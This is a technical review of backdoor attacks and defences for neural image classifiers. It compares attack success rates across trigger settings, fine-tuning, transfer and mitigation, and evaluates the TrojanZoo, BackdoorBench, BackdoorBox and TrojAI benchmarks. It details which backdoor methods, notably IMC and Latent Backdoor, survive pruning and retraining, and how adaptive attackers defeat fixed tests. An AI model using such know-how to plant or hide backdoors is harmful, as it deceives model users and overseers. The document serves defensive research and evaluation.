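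Trigger size mattered less. Enlarging the trigger from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised most success rates by less than 10 points, but it raised Reflection Backdoor's by more than 30. When Pang and colleagues used a single opaque pixel as the trigger, the success rate was 95.1% for BadNets, 98.1% for TrojanNN, 100% for Latent Backdoor and 99.7% for IMC, but 77.7% for Reflection Backdoor.

The one-pixel results were compared with those for larger triggers that had an opacity of only 20%, and the one-pixel test allowed a loss of up to 5 points of clean accuracy instead of 3. An opaque 3 by 3 trigger makes a fairer comparison. BadNets did about equally well with one pixel and with nine, at 95.1% and 94.5%, but Reflection Backdoor fell from 100% to 77.7%.

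The one-pixel result also depends on the images. One pixel is 1/1,024 of a CIFAR-10 image but 1/50,176 of a 224-by-224-pixel image. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, every attack failed with a one-pixel trigger at 70% opacity. The opacity and the dataset both changed, so this test does not show which caused the failure.

Opacity mattered for larger triggers on ImageNet. BadNets reached 90.0% with an opaque trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, but only 11.4% with a trigger of 7 by 7 pixels at 20% opacity, even though the larger trigger covers more than five times the area. Of the seven attacks tested with the faint 7 by 7 trigger, only IMC worked, reaching 96.6%.

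With the same trigger settings, BadNets fell from 72.4% on CIFAR-10 to 64.5% on CIFAR-100. Pang and colleagues think images are harder to redirect when there are more classes. But Targeted Backdoor rose from 11.5% to 23.4%, so the number of classes does not affect every attack in the same way.

### The network and the starting weights

Pang and colleagues found that ResNet was the most vulnerable of the three types of network they tested, followed by DenseNet and then VGG, an older design without connections that skip layers. They suggest that networks that extract features better also pass on the trigger's signal better. The strength of the Latent Backdoor, IMC and Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor attacks varied little between networks.

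An attacker can retrain a clean model or train a backdoored one from scratch. Training from scratch raised the success rate of BadNets from 72.4% to 76.9% and that of TrojanNN from 91.5% to 98.9%. Pang and colleagues argue that retraining searches only near the clean model's weights, while a random start may lead to better ones. The gain for BadNets is not much larger than the chance variation from the choice of test images, so it is weaker evidence than the gain for TrojanNN. IMC had a success rate of 100% either way, but its loss of clean accuracy fell from 2.8 points to 0.9, an improvement that a comparison of success rates alone would miss.

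### Further training and new datasets

A victim who adapts a downloaded model can train either the final classifier alone or the whole network. This choice had little effect on Latent Backdoor but a large effect on BadNets.

| Attack | No further training | Classifier only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 89.6% | 27.1% |
| Reflection Backdoor | 79.2% | 77.0% | 12.4% |
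| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 99.9% | 88.7% |

Training only the classifier leaves the earlier layers as the attacker made them, so they still respond to the trigger. Training the whole network changes those layers too, and training on clean images does not reward keeping the response. Pang and colleagues attribute the survival of Latent Backdoor and IMC to their optimisation methods, but did not test which part of each method was responsible. A paper that reports only that a backdoor "survives fine-tuning" leaves unclear whether the whole network or only the classifier was trained.

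TrojanZoo replaced the final classifier with other kinds, including a support vector machine and a random forest, and concluded that the choice hardly matters. The paper's explanation is that common classifiers respond almost linearly to features, so a trigger that shifts the features towards the target class also shifts the prediction. The conclusion holds for Latent Backdoor and IMC, whose attack success rates stayed at 99.8% or higher, but it is too strong for the other attacks. With a support vector machine, the success rate fell by 7.7 points for BadNets and by 17.7 points for Reflection Backdoor.

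In these tests the victim used the same dataset as the attacker. Pang and colleagues also planted backdoors with opaque triggers using CIFAR-10 and moved the models to ImageNet, where all five attacks failed, with success rates between 7.8% and 9.4%. When they moved models from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, BadNets kept a rate of 77.0%, TrojanNN fell to 26.9%, and the other three scored between 10.0% and 14.3%. All five attacks had reached at least 90% when attacker and victim both used ImageNet.

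Pang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complex images keeps its useful features, and with them its response to the trigger, when it is transferred to simpler images. They also conclude that weaker attacks transfer better, because stronger ones fit the trigger and the model too closely to the original data. The evidence for that second conclusion comes mostly from BadNets. Reflection Backdoor was slightly weaker than TrojanNN on ImageNet, at 94.6% against 95.2%, but transferred less well than TrojanNN did.

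The current version of TrojanZoo omits the transfer procedure that Yao and colleagues designed Latent Backdoor for. If the version that Pang and colleagues tested also omitted it, Latent Backdoor's 10.0% is not evidence against the original attack. Pang and colleagues also do not state whether their transfer tests retrained the whole network or only the classifier. That choice changed BadNets's result by 42 points when the dataset stayed the same.

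### What mitigation removes and what it costs

Pang and colleagues applied five mitigation methods to all eight attacks on CIFAR-10. They do not report the triggers' opacity, but the success rates without a defence are close to those for opaque triggers. The table shows how many percentage points each of the two model sanitisation methods reduced the success rate by, with the remaining rate in brackets.

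| Attack | Rate without defence | Cut by fine-pruning | Cut by adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.3% | 82.9 (10.4%) | 83.2 (10.1%) |
| TrojanNN | 99.9% | 86.5 (13.4%) | 89.6 (10.3%) |
| Reflection Backdoor | 99.8% | 89.1 (10.7%) | 89.8 (10.0%) |
| Targeted Backdoor | 96.7% | 38.0 (58.7%) | 86.2 (10.5%) |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 27.6 (72.4%) | 90.1 (9.9%) |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | 100.0% | 100.0 (0%) | 100.0 (0%) |
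| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 95.3% | 84.5 (10.8%) | 85.3 (10.0%) |
| IMC | 100.0% | 26.9 (73.1%) | 89.7 (10.3%) |

Fine-pruning reduced the success rate of BadNets to about what would be expected from a model without a backdoor, but IMC still succeeded 73.1% of the time. Someone who tested fine-pruning only on BadNets, TrojanNN and Reflection Backdoor would think it almost perfect. Pang and colleagues explain that Latent Backdoor and IMC optimise over all the neurons, not a selected few, so removing rarely used neurons does less damage to the backdoor. This fits their measurements of neuron separation, in which triggered and clean images still activated more distinct sets of neurons after fine-pruning under these two attacks than under the four others measured. The explanation does not cover Targeted Backdoor, which kept a success rate of 58.7%.

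Adversarial retraining worked on all eight attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 to 11.4 points, while fine-pruning lowered it by at most 0.4 points. A defender who does not know whether a model has a backdoor would have to retrain clean models too, and adversarial retraining reduced the clean model's accuracy from 95.4% to 84.3%, more than tripling its errors. Adversarial retraining also took nearly five hours per model, compared with 35 minutes for fine-pruning.

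Pang and colleagues attribute both the benefit and the drawback of adversarial retraining to the way it makes the model give consistent predictions for slightly altered versions of an image. They limited the change to each pixel to 8/255 of the brightness range. An opaque trigger can change a pixel far more than that, so resistance to small changes may not be what removes the backdoor. The method also retrains the model for 50 epochs, and in the fine-tuning tests, ordinary retraining of the whole network was enough to weaken BadNets considerably. The experiment did not include plain fine-tuning as a defence, so it does not isolate the effect of the adversarial part. That part probably adds something against IMC, which kept a success rate of 88.7% after ordinary retraining, although that test used fainter triggers.

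The three input reformation methods did worse overall. Randomised smoothing lowered seven of the eight success rates by no more than 0.5 points, and down-upsampling lowered six of them by no more than 5.4 points. But both methods ran at very mild settings. The smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and down-upsampling shrank images by only 5%. These results rule out those settings, but stronger noise or more shrinking might have removed more triggers while reducing accuracy further. Manifold projection cut the success rate of Reflection Backdoor by 78.6 points but that of BadNets by only 6.0, and it lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points.

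All these figures come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. IMC did better against adversarial retraining when Pang and colleagues adapted it to that defence.

The 2020 manuscript contains another mitigation experiment that is not in the published version. Pang and colleagues tried "unlearning", in which the defender adds a trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels and retrains the model on them. Neural Cleanse then detected no backdoor in the repaired model. ABS had detected only the planted backdoor before the repair, but afterwards it detected one in each of the ten classes, with success rates of about 94%. Pang and colleagues concluded that unlearning tends to create new vulnerabilities.

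That conclusion needs more support. The triggers that ABS recovered from the repaired model were at or just below 16, the maximum size its settings allowed, so the search may have just expanded to that limit. The results also include no clean model retrained and inspected in the same way. Still, a researcher who checked the repair with only one of these detectors would have reported either complete success or complete failure, depending on the detector.

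### Two figures for Reflection Backdoor

Pang and colleagues report two success rates for Reflection Backdoor that differ by 27.1 points. The rate is 52.1% in their comparison of datasets, for CIFAR-10 and a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels at 20% opacity, but 79.2% as the baseline in their tests of mixing modes, trigger shape, starting weights and further training. The setting appears to be the same, because the other four attacks in those tests have exactly the same figures as in the dataset comparison, including 72.4% for BadNets and 91.5% for TrojanNN.

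Both figures were already in the 2020 manuscript, so the discrepancy did not arise during revision for publication. It is also too large to be explained by the choice of test images. Reflection Backdoor selects its triggers from a pool of candidate images, and a second run may have selected better ones. It was also the attack most sensitive to trigger size, so using a larger trigger only for this attack could explain the gap. Another possible explanation is that an old result was left in one of the tables. The paper does not give enough information to tell which explanation is correct.

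Reflection Backdoor's rank relative to BadNets depends on which TrojanZoo figure is used. At 52.1% it is 20.3 points weaker than BadNets, and at 79.2% it is 6.8 points stronger. Anyone who cites TrojanZoo's result for this attack should state which experiment it comes from and, if the order matters to their argument, run both attacks again. Using another framework might not resolve the discrepancy, because implementations of the same attack can differ. BackdoorBox, another shared framework, lists its own implementation of Reflection Backdoor as a "simplified version", according to the project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms.

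The results also contain smaller inconsistencies. Pang and colleagues label the mixing results as coming from opaque triggers, but this label is probably wrong, because the batch-mode figures match those for 20% opacity and BadNets scored 94.5% with an opaque trigger elsewhere. In the 2020 manuscript, Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor and Adversarial Backdoor Embedding both score exactly 68.41% on German traffic signs at 20% opacity. The figure for Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor may be a copying error, because that attack failed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at the same opacity.

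Missing settings can also make a correct reproduction look like a failure. TrojanZoo's project page has quick-start commands for reproducing the paper's results, but the BadNets command does not set the trigger's opacity. The trigger is therefore opaque by default, and the result should be closer to 94.5% than to 72.4%.

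## Choosing between open toolkits and hidden test models

TrojanZoo's code and settings are public, so a user can work out why the quick-start attack is stronger than the published one. But the developer of a detector can also keep adjusting it until it catches the toolkit's particular attacks. TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), instead ran detectors on test models that the detectors' developers could not see. Anyone planning a comparison has to decide which open toolkit to use, if any, and whether to hide the test models.

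### Three open toolkits

*BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023) is a toolkit with 13 attacks and 10 defences. The table compares it with the published version of TrojanZoo and the 2024 version of BackdoorBench.

| | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench | BackdoorBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 attacks, 14 defences | 20 attacks, 32 defences | 13 attacks, 10 defences |
| What the attacker controls | The training of a model that others reuse | Only the data in 12 attacks, training in 7, and 1 attack listed under both | Only the data in 9 attacks, training in 4 |
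| Model-level detectors | 5 | 2 | None |
| Code structure | Layers of shared classes | Mostly flat, with methods wrapped in classes | A shared base class for similar methods |
| Published results | 8 attacks against 12 defences, mostly on one network and one dataset | 11,492 attack-defence pairs on 4 networks and 4 datasets | None in the paper |
| Downloadable models | Released with the code, according to the paper | Backdoored and repaired models, with the poisoned data | Users train their own |
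| Maintenance | Last release November 2023, last recorded change August 2024 | Project page promises continuous updates | Paper promises more methods |

The total number of methods in a toolkit is a poor guide for someone comparing model-level detectors. BackdoorBench has more than twice as many defences as TrojanZoo, but most of them repair a model or look for poisoned data. Only two of them, Neural Cleanse and AEVA, test whether a model contains a backdoor, and AEVA does so without access to the model's internals. BackdoorBox has no such method. For mitigation, however, BackdoorBench offers by far the widest choice.

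Wu and colleagues' 11,492 pairs cover 12 of their 20 attacks and 16 of their 32 defences, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. With four networks and four datasets, a complete set would have 15,360 pairs, so about a quarter are missing. Some of those are impossible. A clean-label attack can poison only images that already belong to the target class, and each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the data, so the attack cannot reach a 5% poisoning rate. Such cases explain only part of the gap, and a user should check that the leaderboard has the pairing they need.

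Testing at several poisoning rates revealed a pattern that a single rate would have missed. Without a defence, attacks generally succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose. After fine-tuning, fine-pruning and two similar defences, the success rate first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues examined one clean-label attack in detail and found that at a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10% it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. Testing a defence only at 10% would therefore overstate how well it works against an attacker who poisons less data.

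The results for Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes, are harder to apply to real use because few customers would accept such inaccurate models. Even without a backdoor, the VGG19 network classified only 44.94% of the test images correctly, and PreAct-ResNet18 classified 57.81% correctly.

BackdoorBench's clearest advantage is its collection of downloadable models. The user picks a dataset, network, attack, defence and poisoning rate, and downloads the poisoned training and test data along with the trained model. Two groups that test defences on the same downloaded model can rule out attack training as a source of differences between their results. They also avoid training the models themselves, which takes considerable computation when a comparison needs many of them.

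### Differences that the method names hide

Sources differ on WaNet's threat model, as they do on that of BadNets. Wu and colleagues classify WaNet as an attack in which the attacker controls training, as its inventors did, while Li and colleagues classify it as one in which the attacker only poisons data. A report that a defence "stops data poisoning, including WaNet" could therefore be correct under only one of the two toolkits' classifications.

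Programs also differ in when they add the trigger. Training programs commonly crop and flip images at random to give the network more variety. If the program adds the trigger after these steps, the trigger always appears whole and in the same place. If it adds the trigger first, cropping may cut part of it off and flipping may move it to the other side. An attacker who can only supply poisoned images has to add the trigger first.

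BackdoorBox lets the user insert the trigger at any point in the sequence of data transformations. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage over TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench, and note that most existing methods add the trigger at the end. If the attacker can only poison data, adding the trigger at the end probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. Li and colleagues do not report how much the order matters, but a user can measure it by running the same attack with the trigger added at the end and then earlier in the sequence.

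Some of their other claims are weaker. They advertise more than 20 methods, but TrojanZoo has 22 and BackdoorBox has 23. They also point out that users can supply their own images and networks, but TrojanZoo allows this too, though it takes more code.

### The present state of the code

According to RepositoryStats' *ain-soph / trojanzoo* page, TrojanZoo has had 18 releases, the latest being version 2.0.3 on 10 November 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *Topic* listing from May 2025 still dates the last change to August 2024. The project therefore seems to have slowed down or stopped. This matters little to someone repeating an old experiment, who needs the code to stay the same, but it is a drawback for testing recent attacks.

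The release history is another reason to record version numbers. TrojanZoo's *Releases* page describes one release as having "huge updates and breaking changes", and another note lists a fix to the loss weights for the German traffic-sign data. Results on that data from before and after the fix may differ because of the fix itself.

BackdoorBench has grown a great deal since its first version in 2022, which had 8 attacks and 9 defences, so "tested on BackdoorBench" is hard to interpret without a date. A later abstract by Wu and colleagues lists the same numbers of attacks, defences and pairs as the 2024 paper, but 23 analysis tools instead of 18. BackdoorBench's installation instructions use Python 3.8, while TrojanZoo needs 3.11, so a user who wants both has to install them separately. BackdoorBench's licence also prohibits commercial use, which could exclude a company that wants to test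 its own products.

The 2023 BackdoorBox paper mentions more than seven contributors and plans for more methods and simpler installation. Plans and promises of updates do not show that anyone is still fixing faults. Before committing to any of the three, a user should check the date of the latest change and how the maintainers have answered recent bug reports.

### What BackdoorBench leaves out

Wu and colleagues required each method to be either a classic or from a recent leading conference or journal, and to be easy to implement and reproduce. The second requirement excluded unstable methods and those with too many settings, which often have several steps that depend on someone else's algorithm or on rules of thumb.

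This selection helps fulfil Wu and colleagues' promise that users can reproduce every result on the BackdoorBench leaderboard. It also makes practical sense for defences, because a defender usually has one suspect model and needs a method that works the first time.

Attackers, by contrast, can retrain a model until the attack works. Suppose an attack has a success rate of 95% in three training runs out of ten and 10% in the other seven. Its average of 35.5% looks weak, and its instability would keep it out of BackdoorBench. But an attacker can train ten models, test them all and publish the best one, with a success rate of 95%. Leaving out unstable attacks therefore probably makes defences look better than they would against a patient attacker.

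The 20 attacks in BackdoorBench do not include IMC or Latent Backdoor, the two that best survived fine-pruning in TrojanZoo's tests. Wu and colleagues may have left them out under the second rule, because both have several steps, or for other reasons. A defence that does well on BackdoorBench still needs to be tested against these two attacks.

### Flat code and shared classes

Wu and colleagues criticise TrojanZoo for relying on many layers of inherited classes. Each class takes part of its behaviour from the one above, so a reader may have to look through several files to see what one attack does. Wu and colleagues consider BackdoorBench's mostly flat structure easier to understand and quicker to learn, especially for academic users.

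TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench both use class inheritance, though they differ in how far they take it. Wu and colleagues write that they put BackdoorBench's methods into inheritable classes to avoid repeating code, and its documentation includes a diagram of the class hierarchy.

Li and colleagues argue for a shared framework. In their toolkit, BackdoorBox, all attacks that only poison data inherit from one base class, and variables with the same function have the same name, so someone who can run one attack can run another with few changes. Some of the attacks that control training work too differently to use the base class. Li and colleagues kept the names consistent but did not force these attacks into the common procedure, which avoids the kind of loss seen with Latent Backdoor in TrojanZoo.

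When methods share classes, a mistake may make all the figures wrong but leave the ranking roughly right. When each method has its own copy of the code, someone may fix a mistake in one copy but miss it in another, which distorts the ranking. But a reader can more easily check a method against its original paper when its code is separate.

Tight integration also makes a toolkit harder to extend. Yu (2024) cites TrojanZoo as a benchmark that is difficult to adapt to new kinds of data, and TrojanZoo still handles only images, which supports this point.

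### How TrojAI tests a detector

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and checks it with an automatic tool. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors. A separate evaluation team made the models, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests and a public leaderboard.

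The programme consisted of a series of rounds, each with its own type of model and task. A typical detection round worked as follows:

1. The evaluation team trained a large set of models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided them into training, test and holdout sets.
2. It published the training set, and the research teams used those models to develop their detectors.
3. A team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a container, a single file that runs in the same way on different computers, and shared the file with NIST.
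4. NIST's server, which checked for new files about every ten minutes, copied the container to an isolated virtual machine and ran it on the hidden test set.
5. For each model, the detector gave a probability that the model contained a backdoor. The server scored these answers and updated the leaderboard.

The virtual machine had no network connection while the detector ran, so the container could not send out information about the test models. If NIST had instead sent the test models to the teams and asked for their answers, people could have examined the models by hand, and the programme wanted detectors that work without human help. For the official results, a container also had to be able to retrain its detector on new models, so others could use the detector after the round.

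Teams could submit about once every 12 hours. They learned a little about the test set from each score, and a team that kept only the changes that raised its score could gradually fit its detector to those particular models. To check for this, the evaluation team ran selected detectors on the holdout set. A detector that did much better on the test set than on the holdout set had probably been tuned to the test set.

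Running other people's research code without supervision was difficult. A detector that worked on its developer's computer might crash in the container, and each attempted fix required another upload and another wait. NIST therefore provided an example container and a second server with a few public models for quick trials. Reese and colleagues still list the engineering work among the main burdens of hidden testing, and write that they had hoped for more participation from the wider research community.

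### The reference models

Over the whole programme, the evaluation team produced 19,264 models in 27 datasets, of which 6,790 were image classifiers. The other datasets covered object detection, text, malware, reinforcement learning and large language models. The image-classification round of February 2021 had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Later rounds had fewer training models because the organisers wanted detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from a few examples. One round in October 2024 had 11 training models and 136 test models.

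In the early image rounds, the evaluation team pasted artificial traffic signs onto photographs of streets and used coloured polygons as triggers. Backdoors were hard to tell apart from ordinary faults. A clean model can look backdoored if it often confuses two classes, or if an attacker can fool it with small changes to an image. The team therefore made its models as accurate as it could and trained them to resist such changes, but false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

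How the evaluation team trained the models also affected which detectors did well. When the team trained every model from a different random start, the weights varied widely, which made backdoors hard to spot by examining them. When it fine-tuned all the models from one public original, a detector could compare each model with that original and look for odd changes. Reese and colleagues write that this made detection significantly easier. The team trained models from scratch where it could, but this was too expensive for large language models. Differences in a detector's scores between rounds may therefore reflect how the models were trained more than the tasks they were trained for.

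The hidden models were also selected from a larger set. Another 28,235 models were left out because they were surplus or did not meet the accuracy requirements. Those requirements excluded weak backdoors as well as poor classifiers, so the scores apply mainly to backdoors that work reliably.

### What the scores rewarded

At first the main score was cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability of a backdoor, the penalty for one model is:

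cross-entropy = −[y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

The leaderboard averaged each detector's cross-entropy loss over all the models, and a lower value was better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor, the penalty is 2.3, but at 0.999 it is 6.9, even though a buyer would wrongly reject the model in either case.

Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers. In one round, a team's cross-entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26 over about 14 submissions, but its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. The evaluation team used ROC-AUC to measure how well a detector separates backdoored from clean models. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

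In a more extreme case from a later round, one team submitted a detector that output only two values, 0 and 0.92. It had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Such a detector would get these scores on 60 backdoored and 60 clean models if it caught every backdoor and raised 5 false alarms. Another submission from the same team had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but the best ROC-AUC of the round, 0.992.

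TrojAI eventually made ROC-AUC its main score for detection. The test models were hidden, but the earlier scoring rule was public, so teams had tuned their detectors to it.

For mitigation, which the programme added in its second phase, the main score was fidelity:

fidelity = (success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Fidelity combines the share of the attack that a defence removes with the share of clean accuracy that it keeps. If clean accuracy does not change, a defence that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% has a fidelity of 0.80, and one that cuts it from 82% to 2% has a fidelity of 0.98. TrojanZoo's attack rate deduction is 80 percentage points in both cases. But because fidelity is a single number, it can hide how a defence got its score. A defence that removes the whole attack and a fifth of the clean accuracy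 also has a fidelity of 0.80.

### Overfitting to models and to rounds

Reese and colleagues examined two ways a detector can look better than it is. It may have memorised the models it was trained on, or it may have learned features peculiar to one round.

Detectors from the February 2021 image round were tested on the public training models and the hidden test and holdout models to see whether they had memorised the training models. Three early submissions from the team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to pass the round's target. Without hidden models, the team might have chosen one of its three earlier versions.

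In the reported examples, from three teams, detectors did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions do not seem to have overfitted them to the test models. This is good evidence that the procedure worked in that round, which had 288 test models and a limit on submissions. A smaller test set or unlimited submissions would offer less protection against overfitting.

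The results across rounds were less encouraging, because detectors often worked only on the models of their own round. Reese and colleagues took the detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models from the other two. The ARM-UCSD team's December detectors did well on December's models but poorly on those from August and February. The TrinitySRITrojAI team's February detectors did well on February's models but not on the earlier ones. Each round still had good detectors, with the best submission reaching a cross-entropy between 0.300 and 0.324.

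Perspecta-PurdueRutgers improved the most. Some of its February detectors also did well on August's models and reasonably on December's. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, but it mainly shows that detectors could handle models from earlier rounds, for which the teams already had training models. None of the team's December detectors did well on the February models, which came later. A defender needs a detector to work on attacks that appear after its release, so the poor results on later rounds matter more.

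Hidden models could not prevent this kind of specialisation, because in each round the evaluation team made the training, test and holdout models by the same procedure. A detector that learned patterns specific to that procedure would do well on all three sets, so revealing the problem requires testing the detector on models made in a different way.

Combining detectors helped to some extent. In the February round, a combination of each team's best detector had a cross-entropy of 0.228, compared with 0.322 for the best single detector. The organisers fitted this combination using the test models' true labels, but scored it on models left out of each fit. Reese and colleagues report that combinations did better on test data but had varied results on holdout data.

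### Sensitivity to a detector's own settings

A leaderboard shows how well a detector performs with the settings its developers chose. Reese and colleagues wanted to know what happens when someone retrains it with other settings. They took two high-scoring detectors, ICSI-2 (ROC-AUC 0.987) and one from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers (0.992). Both use gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees.

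The evaluation team varied one setting at a time, trying 128 values within the range the developers had suggested. For each value, they retrained the detector and ran it on 119 models, which gave 15,232 predictions per setting. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were wrong, meaning that the detector gave a clean model a probability above 0.5 of being backdoored, or a backdoored model a probability below 0.5. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Reese and colleagues report.

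| Setting varied | ICSI-2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers |
|---|---|---|
| Features considered when building trees | 20.6% | – |
| Learning rate | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Number of trees | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Minimum examples needed to split a branch | 1.4% | – |
| Minimum examples at the end of a branch | 1.0% | – |
| Scale of added noise | – | 6.7% |
| Number of noisy samples | – | 6.7% |

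ICSI-2's performance depended heavily on its settings. When the team varied the number of features, 27% of the verdicts on clean models were false alarms, and 14% of the verdicts on backdoored models were misses. These averages over the whole range do not describe the detector at its recommended values, but they show that a user who retrains it for a new kind of model could easily end up with a much worse detector, even within the developers' range.

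Both 6.7% figures for Perspecta-PurdueRutgers come from exactly 1,024 wrong verdicts, which is 8 models times 128 settings. The simplest explanation is that the detector got the same eight models wrong every time and that neither noise setting affected any verdict. If so, the effect of its learning rate is the difference between 9.1% and 6.7%, much less than the table first suggests.

For some settings, including both minimum numbers of examples in ICSI-2, the errors clustered in one part of the range, which a user can avoid. For the learning rate, right and wrong verdicts came from largely overlapping values, so no range is clearly safe to recommend.

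This analysis covers only two detectors and one set of models. It also varied settings one at a time, so it cannot show what happens when two change together. Reese and colleagues describe the models as object detectors, but this may be wrong, because the attack names belong to the programme's malware rounds. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detector's scores also match those from the round with the two-answer detector, which suggests the models came from a round on malicious PDF files in December 2022. If so, the results concern small malware classifiers and may not apply to image models.

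### What hidden models conceal

When they presented TrojanZoo, Pang and colleagues criticised TrojAI because developers who see only a score cannot tell which attacks their detector missed. They also objected that its attacks are fixed in advance, so nobody can test an adaptive attack. They added that TrojAI covered only model-level detectors and relied mainly on one measure of accuracy.

The last two points are now out of date. TrojAI later added mitigation rounds, and its leaderboard shows several scores. The programme was also less closed than Pang and colleagues suggest, since it published its training models and the software that ran the tests. NIST's *TrojAI Resources* page links to code for producing large numbers of models with and without backdoors.

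The objection about causes still stands, and the organisers' own experience supports it. They knew how every model had been made, yet they found it hard to explain why detectors succeeded or failed. Each round varied about 50 model properties on average, and there were too few models to separate the effects. One analysis used software that looks for causal relationships in data. In both rounds for which it gave usable results, it linked detection to training meant to make models resist small changes, a link the organisers had not intended. They suggested varying fewer properties between models in future rounds, as TrojanZoo's experiments already do.

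Other analyses found that detectors were often insensitive to the type of network and the dataset, but strongly affected by the number of epochs, batch size and learning rate used to train the models they inspected. Toolkits fill in settings like these by default. Hidden models can therefore still share defaults, but the organisers choose them and outsiders have fewer ways to notice the problem.

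A more basic limit is that the attacks are fixed. The organisers could make the next round harder after seeing how detectors worked, and they did introduce new kinds of trigger over time. But no fixed set of models can imitate an attacker who has a copy of a detector and can test a backdoored model against it repeatedly before releasing the model.

### Matching the choice to the question

A researcher needs an open toolkit to find out why a detector misses an attack, or whether an attacker could adapt to the detector. TrojanZoo is the best starting point for model-level detectors because it has five of them and lets the user change one part of an attack at a time. Its attacks are old, so the researcher should add recent ones.

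BackdoorBench is the better choice for comparing mitigation methods with each other, or a new method with many published results. Its downloadable models let researchers start from the same victim models as other groups. Anyone making a claim about strong attackers should add attacks that the selection rule may have excluded, starting with IMC.

BackdoorBox suits someone who wants to build a test around their own data and training code, especially if the attacker can only poison images and it matters whether the trigger is added before or after cropping. It provides no published results to compare with, so the user has to run every baseline.

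Hidden testing is the way to check whether a finished detector will work on unfamiliar models. TrojAI's programme has ended, so a team that plans to use its leaderboard should first ask NIST whether it still accepts submissions. A research group can also run a small hidden test itself. One member trains clean and backdoored models, keeps secret which are which, and runs the detector once, after the developers have fixed all its settings. Some of those models should come from a different toolkit or training procedure than the one used in development, because TrojAI's detectors often failed when the training procedure changed.

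## Comparing detectors: thresholds, repeated runs and sample sizes

A detector that flags almost every model will catch most backdoored ones, but it will also reject many clean ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, the share of clean models or inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Results also depend on what each detector knows about the attack, how carefully someone tuned it, and chance. A fair comparison can deal with these matters in this order:

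1. Fix the threat model, so that every detector has the same access to the model, the same clean data and the same knowledge of the trigger.
2. Confirm that each backdoor works by measuring the attack success rate and clean accuracy of every model before running any detector.
3. Include clean models, trained in the same way as the backdoored ones except for the poisoning.
4. Choose one false-positive rate for all detectors, and set each threshold to meet it on clean models or inputs that are not part of the test.
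5. Give every detector the same tuning effort, again on separate models, and freeze its settings before the test.
6. Repeat the test with new random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and retrain the models each time.
7. Report the numbers of detections and false alarms with their uncertainty, and the running time on the same hardware.

TrojanZoo's published detector tests followed only some of these steps, which limits what a reader can conclude from them.

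### STRIP and NEO at a stated 5% false-positive rate

Pang and colleagues tested two input-level detectors, STRIP and NEO, on clean images and copies with opaque triggers. They report fixing the false-positive rate at 5%. At that rate, STRIP caught 99% of IMC inputs but only 7% of BadNets inputs.

The paper's appendix also gives each detector's precision, the share of flagged inputs that really contain a trigger. Because the test used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, the false-positive rate follows from the precision:

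false-positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision

STRIP's precision against BadNets is 0.41, so its false-positive rate is 0.07 × 0.59 / 0.41 ≈ 0.10, twice the stated figure. The table shows the same calculation for all eight attacks.

| Attack | STRIP: caught | STRIP: false positives | NEO: caught | NEO: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7% | 10% | 29% | 0% |
| TrojanNN | 13% | 10% | 23% | 0% |
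| Reflection Backdoor | 34% | 10% | 29% | 0% |
| Targeted Backdoor | 27% | 10% | 36% | about 65% |
| Latent Backdoor | 91% | 10% | 29% | 0% |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | 10% | 9% | 64% | 3% |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 7% | 9% | 28% | 3% |
| IMC | 99% | 10% | 29% | 0% |

Against BadNets, STRIP performed worse than random guessing. It flagged fewer than 10% of triggered images and a larger share of clean ones.

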